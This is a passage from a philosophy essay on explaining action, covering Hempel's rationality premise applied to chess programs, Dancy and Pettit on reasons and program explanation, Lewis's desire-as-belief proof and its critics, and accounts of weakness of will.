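Applied to people, Hempel's premise risks being empty. We usually work out what people want by assuming that they act sensibly on their beliefs, and if we always did so, nobody could turn out to be irrational. Hempel answers that we sometimes have good evidence of both a person's aims and her beliefs, and find that she overlooked a relevant fact, forgot part of her aim or made a mistake in reasoning, especially when she was tired or rushed.

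The danger is smaller in chess, because the rules fix which moves are best whatever the player does. If a program looks up its moves in a tablebase, the premise that it is disposed to play the best move is true of every position in the table. For the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates, the premise combines two claims. The first, that the program plays the move it scores highest, is true by design. The second, that the best move gets the highest score, is a matter of degree. The network solved nearly all of the test puzzles, but AlphaZero's policy network, playing without search, solved little more than half. On large Nim boards, the program trained by Zhou and Riis often had not learned to play the best move.

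For a program, then, the premise is that it is reliable over some range of positions. That may be enough for a spectator who only wants to predict the next move by assuming that the program is trying to win. But the premise is the same whether a program is reliable because it consults a table, because it compares scores, or because training shaped its policy.

Hempel's point about rules applies to programs that search. Suppose a program is comparing two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. After the first move, one reply leaves the program with a 90 per cent chance of winning and the other with 40 per cent. After the second move, both replies leave it with 55 per cent. A program that assumes the strongest reply, as traditional engines do, ranks the second move higher, by 55 to 40. AlphaZero's search averages over the continuations it has examined, so early on it may rank the first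 move higher, by 65 to 55, until it has spent enough of its search on the stronger reply to bring that average below 55. Calling a move "best by the program's own estimates" is therefore incomplete unless we say how the program combines those estimates.

The merits of an option also cannot explain why it was considered. In 1870 Bismarck edited a telegram from the Prussian king so that it would provoke France into war. Hempel notes that Bismarck's reasons explain why he chose to do this once he had thought of it, but not why he thought of it. Likewise, the program cannot choose a winning sacrifice on its merits if it discards the move before examining where it leads.

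### Dancy on facts as reasons

Dray still explains acts by how things seemed to the agent. Jonathan Dancy, in *Practical Reality*, holds that this misidentifies the agent's reason. The cook's reason is that the eggs are ready, not that she believes they are. He argues that people can act for good reasons, so the reason someone acts for must be the sort of thing that could be a good reason. The state of the eggs is what makes it a good idea to take the pan off. If her reason were always a state of her own mind, it would almost never be what counted in favour of her act.

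*Was Sally's reason for running from the bear that she thought it was chasing her?* argues that it was not. It suggests that the opposite answer is tempting because "Sally's belief" can mean either what she believes, which is true or false, or the fact that she believes it, which can explain her running, and we easily confuse the two. When Sally decides to run, she is thinking about the bear, not about her own opinion of it.

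Occasionally a belief is someone's reason for acting. In Dancy's example, a man who believes that pink rats live in his shoes may take the fact that he believes this as a reason to see a doctor. Another man with the same belief just calls a pest controller. If reasons were always beliefs, it would be hard to say how the two men differ.

The obvious problem for Dancy's view is error. Suppose that there is no bear, only a large dog. Sally runs just as fast, but there is now no fact about a bear that could be her reason. Dancy answers that a reason does not have to be true to explain an act. We can say without contradiction that "her reason for running was that a bear was chasing her, though in fact none was". If we say that she ran because, as she believed, a bear was chasing her, we add "as she believed" to show that we aren't claiming that there was a bear, not to make the belief her reason.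 She has to believe it for the explanation to work, but her believing it is not part of the explanation. An alternative response is that her reason was the bear when there was one and her belief when there was not, but this gives two quite different explanations of what looks like the same act done for the same reason.

The sentence about Sally's reason sounds natural, but it is harder to accept that a nonexistent bear explains why she ran, just as it was hard to see how an infidelity that never happened could explain what Othello did. Dancy can say that reasons explain in their own way, but his critics will reply that he has told us what Sally thought counted in favour of running without explaining why she ran.

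In the intervention test, Sally still runs if we remove the bear but leave her belief, and she keeps walking if we leave the bear but remove the belief. So the bear affects whether she runs only through her belief, at least until it reaches her. When there is a bear, it is still relevant because it caused the belief.

A causalist can therefore accept much of what Dancy says. Sally's reason is *what* she believes, that a bear is chasing her, and she acts for that reason if her believing it, together with her wish to stay alive, causes her to run in the right way. On this account the reason is still something in the world, as Dancy wants, and cases of error don't need unusual explanations. The account also answers Davidson's challenge, which Dancy more or less declines. He says that the reasons for which someone acted differ from the other reasons she had because she acted in their light, and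 that this is not a difference in what they caused. This explains little about what the difference consists in. But causalists still have to explain what "in the right way" means.

### Whether being the best move can explain playing it

If facts about the world can explain an act through the agent's beliefs, perhaps a move's merit can explain a program's choice through the score the program gave that move. But merit is an odd sort of cause. The fact that a rook move wins by force is about every possible continuation, most of which nobody will ever play, and such a fact cannot physically affect a circuit.

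In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Philip Pettit returns to program explanation, an idea he developed with Frank Jackson, in which a property explains an event without itself producing it. Suppose that a sealed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. Particular molecules broke the glass by striking it, and the temperature was not a further impact. But the temperature ensured that some molecules would have enough energy to break the glass, and if the ones that did had missed, others would have cracked it.

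In Pettit's definition, a higher-level property programs for an effect if the lower-level state that realises it produces the effect, and any other state that could have realised the property would have produced it too. The property makes a *difference* to the effect if, in addition, its absence programs for the absence of the effect. Pettit thinks this handles Kim's exclusion argument more simply than List and Menzies's proposal does. By this definition, the score in the register from the previous section programs for the rook move, since any pattern of voltages that stored the same score would have led to the same move. Critics object that if the voltages fully cause the move, a property that merely guarantees their presence is not a cause of it.

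The same two questions apply to the explanation "it was the best move". Would the program still have played the move if it had been best for a different reason, for example as a quiet pawn advance rather than a forced checkmate? And would the program have avoided the move if another had been better? For a program that uses a tablebase, the answer to both is yes whenever exactly one move is best. Whatever makes a move the only winning one, the table lists it as winning and the program plays it. When two moves tie for best, their merit explains why the program played one of the two, but something else must explain which one it played.

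A weak player can find the best move and still fail both tests. Suppose a beginner gives check whenever she can, and in one game the check is the only winning move. She would have given check even if it had lost her queen, and if a quiet move had won instead, she would have missed it. So she did not choose the move because it was the best, although it was the best and she chose it on purpose. The program that picks legal moves at random fails for the same reason.

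Strong programs are harder to classify. Read strictly, Pettit's definition requires that *any* way of being best would have led to the move, and no fallible program meets that requirement. Even Leela missed a forced checkmate after a long search. If we require only that nearly every way of being best would have led to the move, as Woodward does for the ways of storing a score, then merit explains most of a strong program's good moves in the kinds of position it handles well, but few of them in positions where it is usually wrong.

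If the program chose the rook move because it was best, it would have scored the move lower had it been a blunder. We can't infer this from knowing only that the move got the highest score, so the explanation adds something to the score reading. An engineer could test it by moving a distant pawn so that the rook move no longer wins, and checking whether the program still chooses it. She would need many such pairs of positions, altered in different ways, because a program might react to the pawn itself rather than to its effect on the result.

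But the machine differs from the flask in an important way. Boiling water consists of moving molecules, so its temperature almost guarantees that some of them are energetic, whereas a high score in a machine is not part of what makes a move best. The move would be best even if nobody had built the machine, and its merit ensures a high score only if the program is reliable, which is Hempel's premise again. Bliss and Fernandez (2010) raise a further doubt in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*. They argue that Jackson and Pettit's framework works for higher-level properties but overlooks how these differ from higher-order ones. In a common use of the terms, a higher-level property, such as temperature, belongs to a whole made of smaller parts, while a higher-order property is that of having some other property that meets a condition. Being the best move seems to be a higher-order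 property, since it consists in having some feature that secures a better result than the alternatives. If Bliss and Fernandez are right, program explanation may not cover merit.

### Moral facts and moral judgements

Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether an act's being wrong can explain why people judge it wrong. Gilbert Harman started it in 1977 by comparing two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton". The best explanation of her thought includes the proton. The other observer rounds a corner, sees some youths setting fire to a cat and thinks at once that what they are doing is wrong. Harman says that to explain this thought we need to mention the burning cat and the observer's moral upbringing, but we don't need to assume that the act really is wrong.

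Nicholas Sturgeon replied that we should ask what the observer would have thought if the act had not been wrong. For it not to be wrong, it would have to be different in some other way. The youths might be burning a stuffed toy, for example. She would not have judged that wrong, so the wrongness seems relevant to her judgement. Harman answered that someone who thinks wrongness has no effects could accept all of this. If wrongness always accompanies cruelty, and cruelty causes the judgement, then the judgement will vary with the wrongness even if the wrongness does not cause it.

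Sturgeon's side can resist by appealing to program explanation, on which an act's wrongness ensures that it has some feature, such as cruelty, that causes people to condemn it. As with the chess player, though, this requires people to be good at detecting wrongs of many kinds, and for centuries most people in slave-owning societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. Some recent work therefore defends a narrower claim, that an act's harmfulness explains a pattern psychologists have found in moral judgements, and leaves other moral properties to be settled one at a time. That claim is easier to support, but a sceptic like Harman can accept it by treating harm as an ordinary natural fact. We can check how far a chess player's judgements follow the merits by using a tablebase, but there is no agreed table of right and wrong acts, so anyone who checks whether people's moral judgements are reliable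 has to rely on her own.

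## Whether a judgement of value can move an agent without a separate desire

A person can work out which option is best and still not take it, so something has to turn the judgement into an act. In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), David Lewis imagines that you are voting on which of two candidates a philosophy department should hire. Neiss is an old friend of yours, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but a little better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. A belief about what is good seems to have moved you against your desires.

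Suppose you hire a candidate because you believe she is the better one. Followers of David Hume think that you must also have wanted to hire the better candidate. Thomas Nagel and John McDowell think that the belief can move you by itself. On a much older view, wanting something is a way of seeing it as good, so the judgement and the desire are not separate.

### Hume's view and the argument from direction of fit

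Hume held that reasoning tells us what is true and what leads to what, but never moves us unless we already care about the result. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the total wouldn't move him if he didn't. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) connects this to Hume's general refusal to accept necessary connections between distinct things. On Hume's view, no belief requires any particular desire, even in a perfectly rational person. If the judgement that Meane is better is a belief, it moves only someone who wants the better candidate.

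Lewis defends Hume by distinguishing warm desires from cold ones. Your desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm, because you take pleasure in the prospect. Your desire to hire the best philosopher is cold, but it can still move you. This deals with the example, but as Christian Piller notes in *Doing What Is Best*, Lewis uses "desire" for every state that moves us. That makes it true by definition that only desires move us, and we still have to ask whether some of those states are beliefs about value.

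*The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) gives an argument that doesn't rely on this definition. Beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit", since only beliefs are meant to match the world. If you believe that the kettle is full and then see that it is empty, the belief tends to disappear, but a desire for it to be full remains and disposes you to fill it. Someone who acts for a reason has a goal. Having a goal also disposes her to change the world, so the state that gives her the goal is a desire.

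Many philosophers accept some version of this conclusion. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) defends a strong version, on which nobody acts without a desire. Smith himself calls the Humean view a "dogma", as Law notes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*. But even if the argument is sound, it shows only that a desire is present when someone acts for a reason. The belief that Meane is better might have produced the desire to hire him without depending on any earlier desire. Philip Pettit complained in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had neither identified the central issue between the two sides nor given arguments that would settle it.

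Another possibility is what philosophers call a "besire", a single state that is both a belief and a desire. Under Smith's test, a belief disappears when the agent sees that the world doesn't match it, while a desire persists. A besire can do both without contradiction, because the belief and the desire would be about different things. Suppose that a woman has a besire about visiting her uncle. It would disappear if she learned that her visit would do him no good, but it would persist if she merely noticed that she hadn't visited him yet.

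*Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution* (Suikkanen, 2023) quotes a case from Alfred Mele that is more of a problem for besires. A woman has helped her ailing uncle for years, believing she is required to. After her husband and children die in a plane crash, she becomes clinically depressed. She still believes she should help her uncle but has no motivation to do it. If the belief and the motivation were a single state, she could not have lost one and kept the other. A defender of besires could say that she no longer really believes she should help, but Suikkanen thinks it more plausible that the depression has left her judgement unchanged.

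Mele's case is much weaker evidence for Hume, because a healthy person's judgement might move her by itself even though depression can stop it from doing so.

### Beliefs that need no help

Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that Humeans misunderstand what the presence of a desire shows. He agrees that anyone who acts on purpose wants to do what she does. But some desires, such as hunger, come over us, and we arrive at others by deliberating. Suppose Nora learns she will be living in Italy next year and starts to study Italian. We can say that she wants to learn it, but on Nagel's account the prospect of living there explains both her wanting to learn and her learning. We needn't suppose that she had to have an earlier desire for the prospect to motivate her.

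A Humean will say that Nora must already have wanted her future to go well. Nagel replies that desires alone don't explain even the simplest reasoning about means. Thirst could conceivably cause someone to want to put a coin in a pencil sharpener, but that would be a strange compulsion. Putting a coin in a drinks machine is different because the thirsty person sees that it will get her a drink, and so sees a reason to do it. Davidson's climber raises a similar problem, since his want and belief made his grip loosen without his acting on them. If seeing a reason can give us a new desire in the drinks machine case, Nagel sees no ground for saying that a new desire must always start from an old one.

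That last step is the doubtful one. Humeans can agree that reasoning passes motivation from ends to means and still hold that the motivation must come from somewhere, as the drinker's came from thirst. Nora's case supports Nagel better, and there the two sides describe the same behaviour differently.

McDowell holds that a virtuous person's view of her situation can move her to act without a separate desire. Suppose a kind host notices a shy guest standing alone. McDowell thinks her understanding of the guest's situation is enough to explain why she goes over to him. He thinks someone who felt no inclination to go over would not see the situation quite as she does, even if he could list the same facts. We may add that she wanted to help, but we say this because we already know that her understanding of the situation moved her.

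This is hard to test. If we count someone as seeing the situation properly only when it moves him, we can never find a person who sees it properly and is unmoved. The seeing would then include the motivation, so it could not cause the motivation under Woodward's requirement that we be able to set a cause and its effect independently. The host's way of seeing could still cause her to walk across the room, but a Humean would say it does so because part of it is a desire.

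Suikkanen asks which is more likely to have evolved: judgements of value that produce motivation directly, or judgements that do so only with the help of a further state, such as a standing desire to do whatever one ought to do. He assumes that early humans benefited from planning and cooperating. A group might hunt by finding the animals, chasing them to a certain place and releasing traps. Everybody would prefer the easy job of releasing the traps, so the hunters have to agree on who ought to do what, and their judgements then have to affect what they are motivated to do. Suikkanen argues that direct motivation would have been more reliable, and so was more likely to evolve.

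This gives the direct view some support, but probably not much. A standing desire that almost everyone has, and that almost never fades, would be nearly as reliable. The direct arrangement isn't perfectly reliable either, as Mele's example of a depressed woman shows. Suikkanen allows for her by saying that the judgement motivates an agent unless something is wrong with her, such as depression. The Humean explains the woman's case by a missing desire, while Suikkanen explains it by the failure of a condition the judgement needs in order to motivate her. To test which explanation is right, we would have to remove someone's desire to do what is best without changing anything else about her, and depression changes far too much to serve as that test.

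### Desiring as seeing something as good

Aristotle held that we always desire something that is good or appears good to us, and the medieval scholastics summed this up in the slogan that whatever is desired is desired under the guise of the good. Davidson came close to this view in 1978, although in 1963 he had allowed that a man might have a yen to drink paint without thinking it worth doing. A cook adds sage to her stew because she wants it to taste better. Her belief that sage will improve the taste supports adding it when combined with "It is desirable to improve the taste", but not when combined with "I improve the taste". So Davidson thinks the natural way to express her desire is as a value judgement.

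In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) argues that the view that desiring something involves seeing it as good conflates two stories about action. In the first, a man wants to know the time, believes that looking at his watch will tell him, and so looks. In the second, he looks because he grasps something that justifies looking. The first story doesn't contain a justification. If the man had an aversion to knowing the time, the same belief would lead him not to look. The view seems to combine the stories by putting the justification inside the desire.

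Velleman's first objection is that small children want things long before they have any idea of something being worth wanting. We seem to teach them that idea partly by correcting desires they already have. A defender can answer that perhaps desiring something is regarding it as good without having the extra thought "this is good". Similarly, someone who believes that it is raining regards that as true without having the extra thought "it is true that it is raining".

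Velleman is not satisfied with this answer. He grants that to desire something is to regard it as something to be made true. But he denies that a desire must be an attempt to get right what ought to be made true, in the way that a belief is an attempt to get right what is true. He complains that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square", who never does anything without seeing value in it. He wants a theory that allows for people who are silly, disaffected or satanic.

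Michael Stocker had already collected examples of such people in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). People who feel hurt or envious often want simply to harm someone, and not always the person who hurt them. Someone whose day has gone badly may decide to ruin the little he achieved. Gary Watson gives the example of a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, though he sees no value in the injury.

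Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, reply that these cases depend on what we take the person to want. An abandoned lover who wants his former partner to suffer may not see her suffering as good. But he may want to get even with her, and to think of an act as getting even is to think of it as good in at least one respect. They treat even irrational wishes for revenge as primitive forms of a desire for justice. They find it less plausible that a sadist could want to do harm without wanting something else from it, such as pleasure or power.

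That may be right about revenge. It is harder to believe about the man who ruins the day's work, unless he is getting even with the day, as Boyle and Lavin are willing to say. They could probably find some good in any desire by redescribing its object, so a critic will suspect that nothing could count against the thesis. They answer that the thesis is meant to clarify what desiring is, so we can't test it by consulting our intuitions about when to use the word "desire". In their view, philosophers reject the thesis mainly because they assume that a desire explains an act only by causing movements. On the Aristotelian alternative, we explain an act by the good it is for, much as we explain an animal's behaviour or a plant's growth.

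Another objection is Kieran Setiya's argument that merely seeing an act as good is not enough to make it intelligible to the agent. A case in Boswell's *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* seems to show that he is right. A man named Dave was walking home one night when he saw a car coming. It struck him that he should kneel in the road and let it hit him, and this seemed to make perfect sense, so he knelt. The car stopped in time, but twenty-five years later Dave still had no idea why he had done it.

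Boswell replies that the agent must see something more specific in the act, such as that it would be kind or fun. Dave had only a bare sense that he should kneel. If Boswell is right, it isn't enough for desire to present its object as good in the way that belief presents its object as true, because that doesn't specify what is good about it. The particular value has to be part of what the agent has in mind. This brings back the problem about children, which Boswell hopes to solve by allowing that a child can represent the value of something without having a concept of that value.

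Even if the guise of the good is true, it doesn't make desires evaluative judgements in the sense of rankings. The squash player may see the blow as good in one respect, as a way of getting even, and still rank it far below shaking hands. A person deciding what to do usually sees some good in several options. To explain why she chose one, we would need to know whether her ranking made any difference.

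### Lewis's proof

Lewis thought he could refute one version of the claim that beliefs about value guarantee matching desires. The version he chose says that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. He stated it in decision theory, which represents an agent's beliefs by probabilities and her desires by numbers. Write $D(A)$ for how desirable she finds the prospect $A$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $G_A$ for the claim that $A$ is good. The "desire-as-belief" thesis is then

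$$D(A) = P(G_A).$$

If you are 70 per cent sure that it would be good for the department to hire Meane, you desire to degree 0.7 that the department hire him.

In its simpler form, the proof needs two further assumptions. One is that a rational agent who learns something updates her probabilities by the usual rule: she rules out the possibilities that the new information excludes and keeps the others in the same proportions. The other is "invariance", which says that learning that $A$ is true does not change how desirable $A$ is. Write $D_A$ for her desires after she has learned $A$. By invariance, $D_A(A) = D(A)$. The thesis must hold after she has learned $A$ as well as before, so $D_A(A) = P(G_A \mid A)$, the probability that $A$ is good given that it is true. Putting these together gives

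$$P(G_A \mid A) = D_A(A) = D(A) = P(G_A).$$

So the probability that $A$ is good must be the same whether or not we take $A$ to be true. The thesis is supposed to hold for all rational agents at all times, so this must remain the case whatever the agent learns, but it doesn't. Suppose you have not heard the department's decision and think these four possibilities equally likely. Then a reliable colleague says, "If they didn't hire Meane, they missed a good appointment." This rules out only the last possibility.

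| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| They hired Meane, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They hired Meane, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They did not hire him, and it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They did not hire him, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Probability that hiring him is good** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **The same probability, given that they hired him** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

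The remark amounts to "$A$, or $A$ is good". Before you hear it, both probabilities are 1/2 and there is no conflict. Afterwards, the thesis gives your desire that they hire Meane a strength of 2/3, while the thesis and invariance together give it a strength of 1/2. The desire can't have both strengths, so Lewis concludes that we must give up either the thesis or the usual rule for learning, and that we should give up the thesis.

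The proof doesn't depend on that remark. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, instead use the information that $A$ and "$A$ is good" are not both true. With the same starting probabilities, the two figures in the last rows become 1/3 and 0. The thesis survives only in trivial cases, such as when an agent is already certain of all the relevant facts. Weakening it to say that desire roughly matches belief doesn't help, because the two numbers can move far apart, as Hájek and Pettit point out.

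### What to give up

*Defending desire-as-belief* (Price, 1989) replaced the thesis with a conditional one, on which the strength of a desire for $A$ equals the probability that $A$ is good, given that $A$ is true. In the example, your desire that they hire Meane is then 1/2 both before and after your colleague speaks. The proof does not apply to this version, because learning $A$ does not change a probability that is already conditional on $A$.

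Lewis answered that Price's thesis amounts to another one, on which everyone's desire for $A$ equals the probability, given $A$, of a single claim, that something objectively good happens. Rational people with the same evidence and the same initial probabilities would then have to want the same things. Lewis did not try to refute this thesis. He thought it wasn't the sort of opposition to Hume he had set out to discuss.

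Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's own assumptions lead to something like Price's thesis. Let $H$ be the claim that something good happens. A rational agent is certain that it would be good if $H$ were true and certain that it would not be good if $H$ were false. By the desire-as-belief thesis, $D(H) = 1$ and $D(\text{not-}H) = 0$. Lewis also accepts that the desirability of a prospect is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. We can apply this to a trivial truth $T$, such as $1 = 1$, dividing the possibilities first by $H$ and then by $A$:

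$$D(T) = 1 \times P(H) + 0 \times P(\text{not-}H) = P(H),$$

$$D(T) = D(A)\,P(A) + D(\text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A).$$

Suppose that the agent learns $A$. The second line reduces to $D(A)$ and the first becomes $P(H \mid A)$, so $D(A) = P(H \mid A)$. By the thesis, the probability that $A$ is good is therefore a probability conditional on $A$. If so, the table of four possibilities was a mistake, because it treated "they hired Meane" and "hiring Meane is good" as if they could vary freely. Campbell adds that $H$ can differ from one agent to another, so his conclusion does not imply that rational people must want the same things.

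This argument may only replace one difficulty with another. Lewis argued in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no claim can have a probability that always equals the probability of one thing given another. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis could use this result to show that there is no claim "$A$ is good" of the kind the thesis needs, but he replies that the result is controversial.

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it assumes "hiring Meane is good" means the same thing before and after you learn something. Suppose instead that what "good" refers to depends on the speaker's state of mind, as what "here" refers to depends on the speaker's location. On one such theory, "it is good that they hire Meane" means "I approve of their hiring Meane". When your colleague's remark changes your beliefs and desires, it may also change what the sentence means, and the probabilities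 of the old claim then no longer determine what you should desire. Hájek and Pettit think the same reply works for "right". If the right act for you is the one with the most expected good according to your own probabilities, then what counts as right for you changes when those probabilities do.

Lewis anticipated this reply and called it too easy. Theories of this kind also face an old objection: if you say that hiring Meane is good and a colleague says that it is not, each of you is reporting your own attitude, and you don't really disagree. Hájek and Pettit answer that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval is a sign that something has gone wrong with one of them, so they still have something to argue about. This seems a fair answer, but the approval theory still poses a problem for anyone who thinks beliefs move people to act. It treats your belief that hiring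 Meane is good as a belief about your own approval, and the approval, which is not a belief, is the more obvious candidate for what made you vote for him.

Bradley and List keep the thesis by separating facts from values. They describe each possibility by a factual state, such as who gets the job, and an evaluative state, which specifies what is good. The two states are probabilistically independent, so an agent who learns only facts never changes her probability that hiring Meane is good. Lewis's proof fails for her because it depends on her learning that "they hired Meane, or hiring Meane is good", which is not purely factual.

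But people do learn such things, and not only from odd remarks. If the department usually makes good appointments, then news that it has hired Meane is evidence that hiring him was good. Bradley and List agree that facts and values can be correlated like this, but they say that invariance is then implausible, because you would expect to think better of the appointment on hearing that the department made it. They conclude that nobody needs to hold all three claims that generate the contradiction: that desire always matches belief about goodness, that learning $A$ never changes the desire for $A$, and that the truth of $A$ is sometimes correlated with its being good. Humeans drop the first, and their opponents can drop either of the others.

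Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson go further in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), arguing that invariance is inconsistent with the usual form of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. On that theory, the desirability of a prospect measures how welcome the news of it would be. Suppose that getting a job is worth 20 points more to a candidate than not getting it, and that no news is worth 0. If she thinks she has an even chance, hearing that she has got it is worth 10. If she is already 90 per cent sure, it is worth only 2, and hearing that she hasn't got it is worth −18. If she is certain, hearing that she has got it is worth nothing. So the desirability of getting the job falls as its probability rises, even though she doesn't think the job any worse.

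This looks like a good reason to reject the proof, but the thesis has another defect, unrelated to invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off your boat and will drown unless someone saves them. You are nearly certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the thesis your desire that someone save her is close to 1. Saving both is about twice as desirable, but under the thesis your desire to save both cannot be almost 2, because no probability is greater than 1. If you were 90 per cent sure that saving Ann is good and 95 per cent sure that saving both is good, your desire to save both would be barely stronger than your desire to save Ann. That is absurd, because after pulling Ann out you would still go to great lengths to save Bob.

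The obvious repair is to let goodness come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires a thing in proportion to how much good she expects from it:

$$D(A) = \sum_g g \times P(A \text{ is good to degree } g).$$

Suppose that people desire an outcome to the degree that they expect it to be good. Then someone who is sure that saving one friend is good to degree 1 and saving both is good to degree 2 desires saving both twice as much. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this thesis is consistent with Jeffrey's decision theory, provided that the content of claims about goodness can vary. This condition brings their view close to Hájek and Pettit's.

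Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept his thesis. This also suggests that Lewis's proof was less relevant to Hume than it seemed. The thesis that Lewis attacked is about how a rational agent's desires match her beliefs, and it leaves open which of them, if either, produces the other. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, Smith himself allows that rationality may require us to desire what we believe to be good. An agent could meet this requirement with the same degrees of belief and desire whether her beliefs shaped her desires, her desires shaped her beliefs, or her upbringing shaped both.

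### Acting against one's better judgement

If judging an option best always produced the strongest desire for it, nobody would knowingly take a worse one. Davidson considered this problem in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). He found three principles hard to deny:

1. If an agent wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the first if she does either of them intentionally.
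2. If an agent judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, she wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes act akratically, intentionally doing one thing while judging that another available option would be better.

The first two seem to imply that nobody ever does what the third says people sometimes do.

Akrasia doesn't have to involve giving in to temptation. In Davidson's example, a man has just got comfortable in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. Skipping one night won't harm them, and getting up will spoil his rest. He concludes that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes his teeth anyway.

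Davidson begins his solution by comparing reasons for acting with evidence. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky the night before makes a fine day likely. We can accept both statements because each is conditional on a different piece of evidence. Similarly, the man can judge that getting up is better given the state of his teeth, and that staying in bed is better given his comfort. His judgement that staying in bed is better "all things considered" takes in all of his reasons, but it is still conditional on them. It is not yet the unconditional judgement that staying in bed is better.

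Davidson holds that the second principle applies only to unconditional judgements. The man who gets up wants to get up more, and he judges unconditionally that it is better. This doesn't contradict his all-things-considered judgement, just as forecasting a fine day doesn't contradict admitting that most of the evidence points to rain. All three principles can therefore be true. The man is still irrational, because a rational person does what she judges best on all the reasons available to her. He has a reason for getting up, and it caused him to get up, but he has no reason for acting on it rather than on the better ones.

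Davidson's account is weakest on someone who reaches an unconditional conclusion and ignores it. A smoker can apparently think "I shouldn't have this cigarette", with no "given that" attached, while she is lighting it. On Davidson's account this is impossible, since she must have judged unconditionally that smoking it was better. The only evidence that she made this judgement seems to be that she smoked. If we always infer unconditional judgements from the act, then by Woodward's standard they cannot cause it.

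C. C. W. Taylor objects in *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) that Davidson has merely rephrased the problem. Taylor would give up the second principle instead. He thinks Plato accepted it because he took people to be mainly self-interested, and R. M. Hare because he took value judgements to imply desires. Taylor criticises both views and proposes a subtler connection between judging, wanting and acting.

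Watson, who described the squash player, also explains how the second principle could fail. In "Free Agency" (1975) he distinguishes a person's valuational system from her motivational system. The valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead her to judge what to do. The motivational system consists of the considerations that actually move her. When she acts freely, the two agree. In the squash player they disagree, because he wants to hit his opponent but doesn't value doing so. If he hit him, he would be acting on his motivational system against his valuational system.

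This is a natural description of akrasia, but it doesn't explain why the systems agree as often as they do. A person's values may shape what moves her, or her upbringing may have given her matching values and motives, neither of which affects the other. In the second case, her judgement would predict her action without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

There is an older and more radical response, which denies that the smoker still thinks she should refrain when she lights up. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody willingly takes what she believes to be the worse of two options. Pleasures look larger when they are close, as objects do, so a person who gives in to one has misjudged its size. The psychologist George Ainslie has proposed a modern mechanism for such changes of mind. He argues that we discount future rewards steeply at first and then more gently,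 so that a reward's present value is roughly its size divided by one plus the delay. Measure the delay in days, and suppose that someone can have a reward of 60 in five days or one of 100 in eight. Today they are worth

$$\frac{60}{1+5} = 10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100}{1+8} \approx 11.1,$$

so she plans to wait for the larger one. When the fifth day comes, the smaller reward is worth 60 and the larger one only $100/(1+3) = 25$. She takes the smaller reward and may regret it a week later. At the moment of choice, though, she took the option that she ranked higher. If she discounted by a fixed percentage each day, her ranking of the two would never reverse.

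Aristotle took a position in between. He thought that a person with a strong desire can have knowledge without properly using it, like a drunk who recites verses without taking in their meaning. The smoker who says "I shouldn't" might also be saying the words without using what he knows.

Shifts in judgement probably explain many apparent cases of akrasia, especially those in which a tempting reward is close at hand. Richard Holton argues that much of what we call weakness of will is revising our resolutions too easily, which someone can do without acting against her judgement at the time. But shifts in judgement are unlikely to explain every case. The man who gets up to brush his teeth isn't tempted by a nearby pleasure. He might complain all the way to the bathroom that this is silly, and we would have no reason to think he had changed his mind unless we already held a theory that required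 it.

If real akrasia occurs, judging an option best is not enough to make a person choose it. The same may be true of language models that choose against a value ranking decodable from their internal activity. But the judgement can still be a cause when the person does choose that option, just as striking a match causes it to light even though a damp match would stay unlit. To check whether this ever happens with a smoker, we can apply the intervention test to an evening when she refuses a cigarette. Her judgement was a cause of her refusal if, with the same craving, she would have smoked had she judged it best to. It was not a cause if she would have refused anyway, perhaps out of habit.

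## Whether an agent can regard its own judgement as the cause of its choice

An observer can ask whether the smoker would have lit the cigarette if she had judged it best to. It is harder for her to ask this about herself while she is still deciding. Suppose she is sure that she always does what she judges best, and that she will judge it best to refuse. Then she is certain that she won't smoke. But to judge refusing better than smoking, she has to ask what smoking would lead to.

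A common way to answer such a question is with a conditional probability. The probability that she will cough all night, given that she smokes, is

$$P(\text{cough} \mid \text{smoke}) = \frac{P(\text{cough and smoke})}{P(\text{smoke})}.$$

If she is certain that she won't smoke, both numbers on the right are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. So if her judgement determines what she does, and she knows how she will judge, she seems unable to make the comparison that the judgement depends on.

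### Deliberation and prediction

Some philosophers think that deliberating agents should not assign any probabilities to their options. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends this view, which he shares with Wolfgang Spohn. His "weak thesis" is that someone who is choosing must regard each option as a serious possibility, so she can't be certain that she will reject it. His "strong thesis" is that she should not assign probabilities to her options at all. Both theses apply only to the choice she is making now. She can predict what she will choose next week, and other people can predict what she will choose now.

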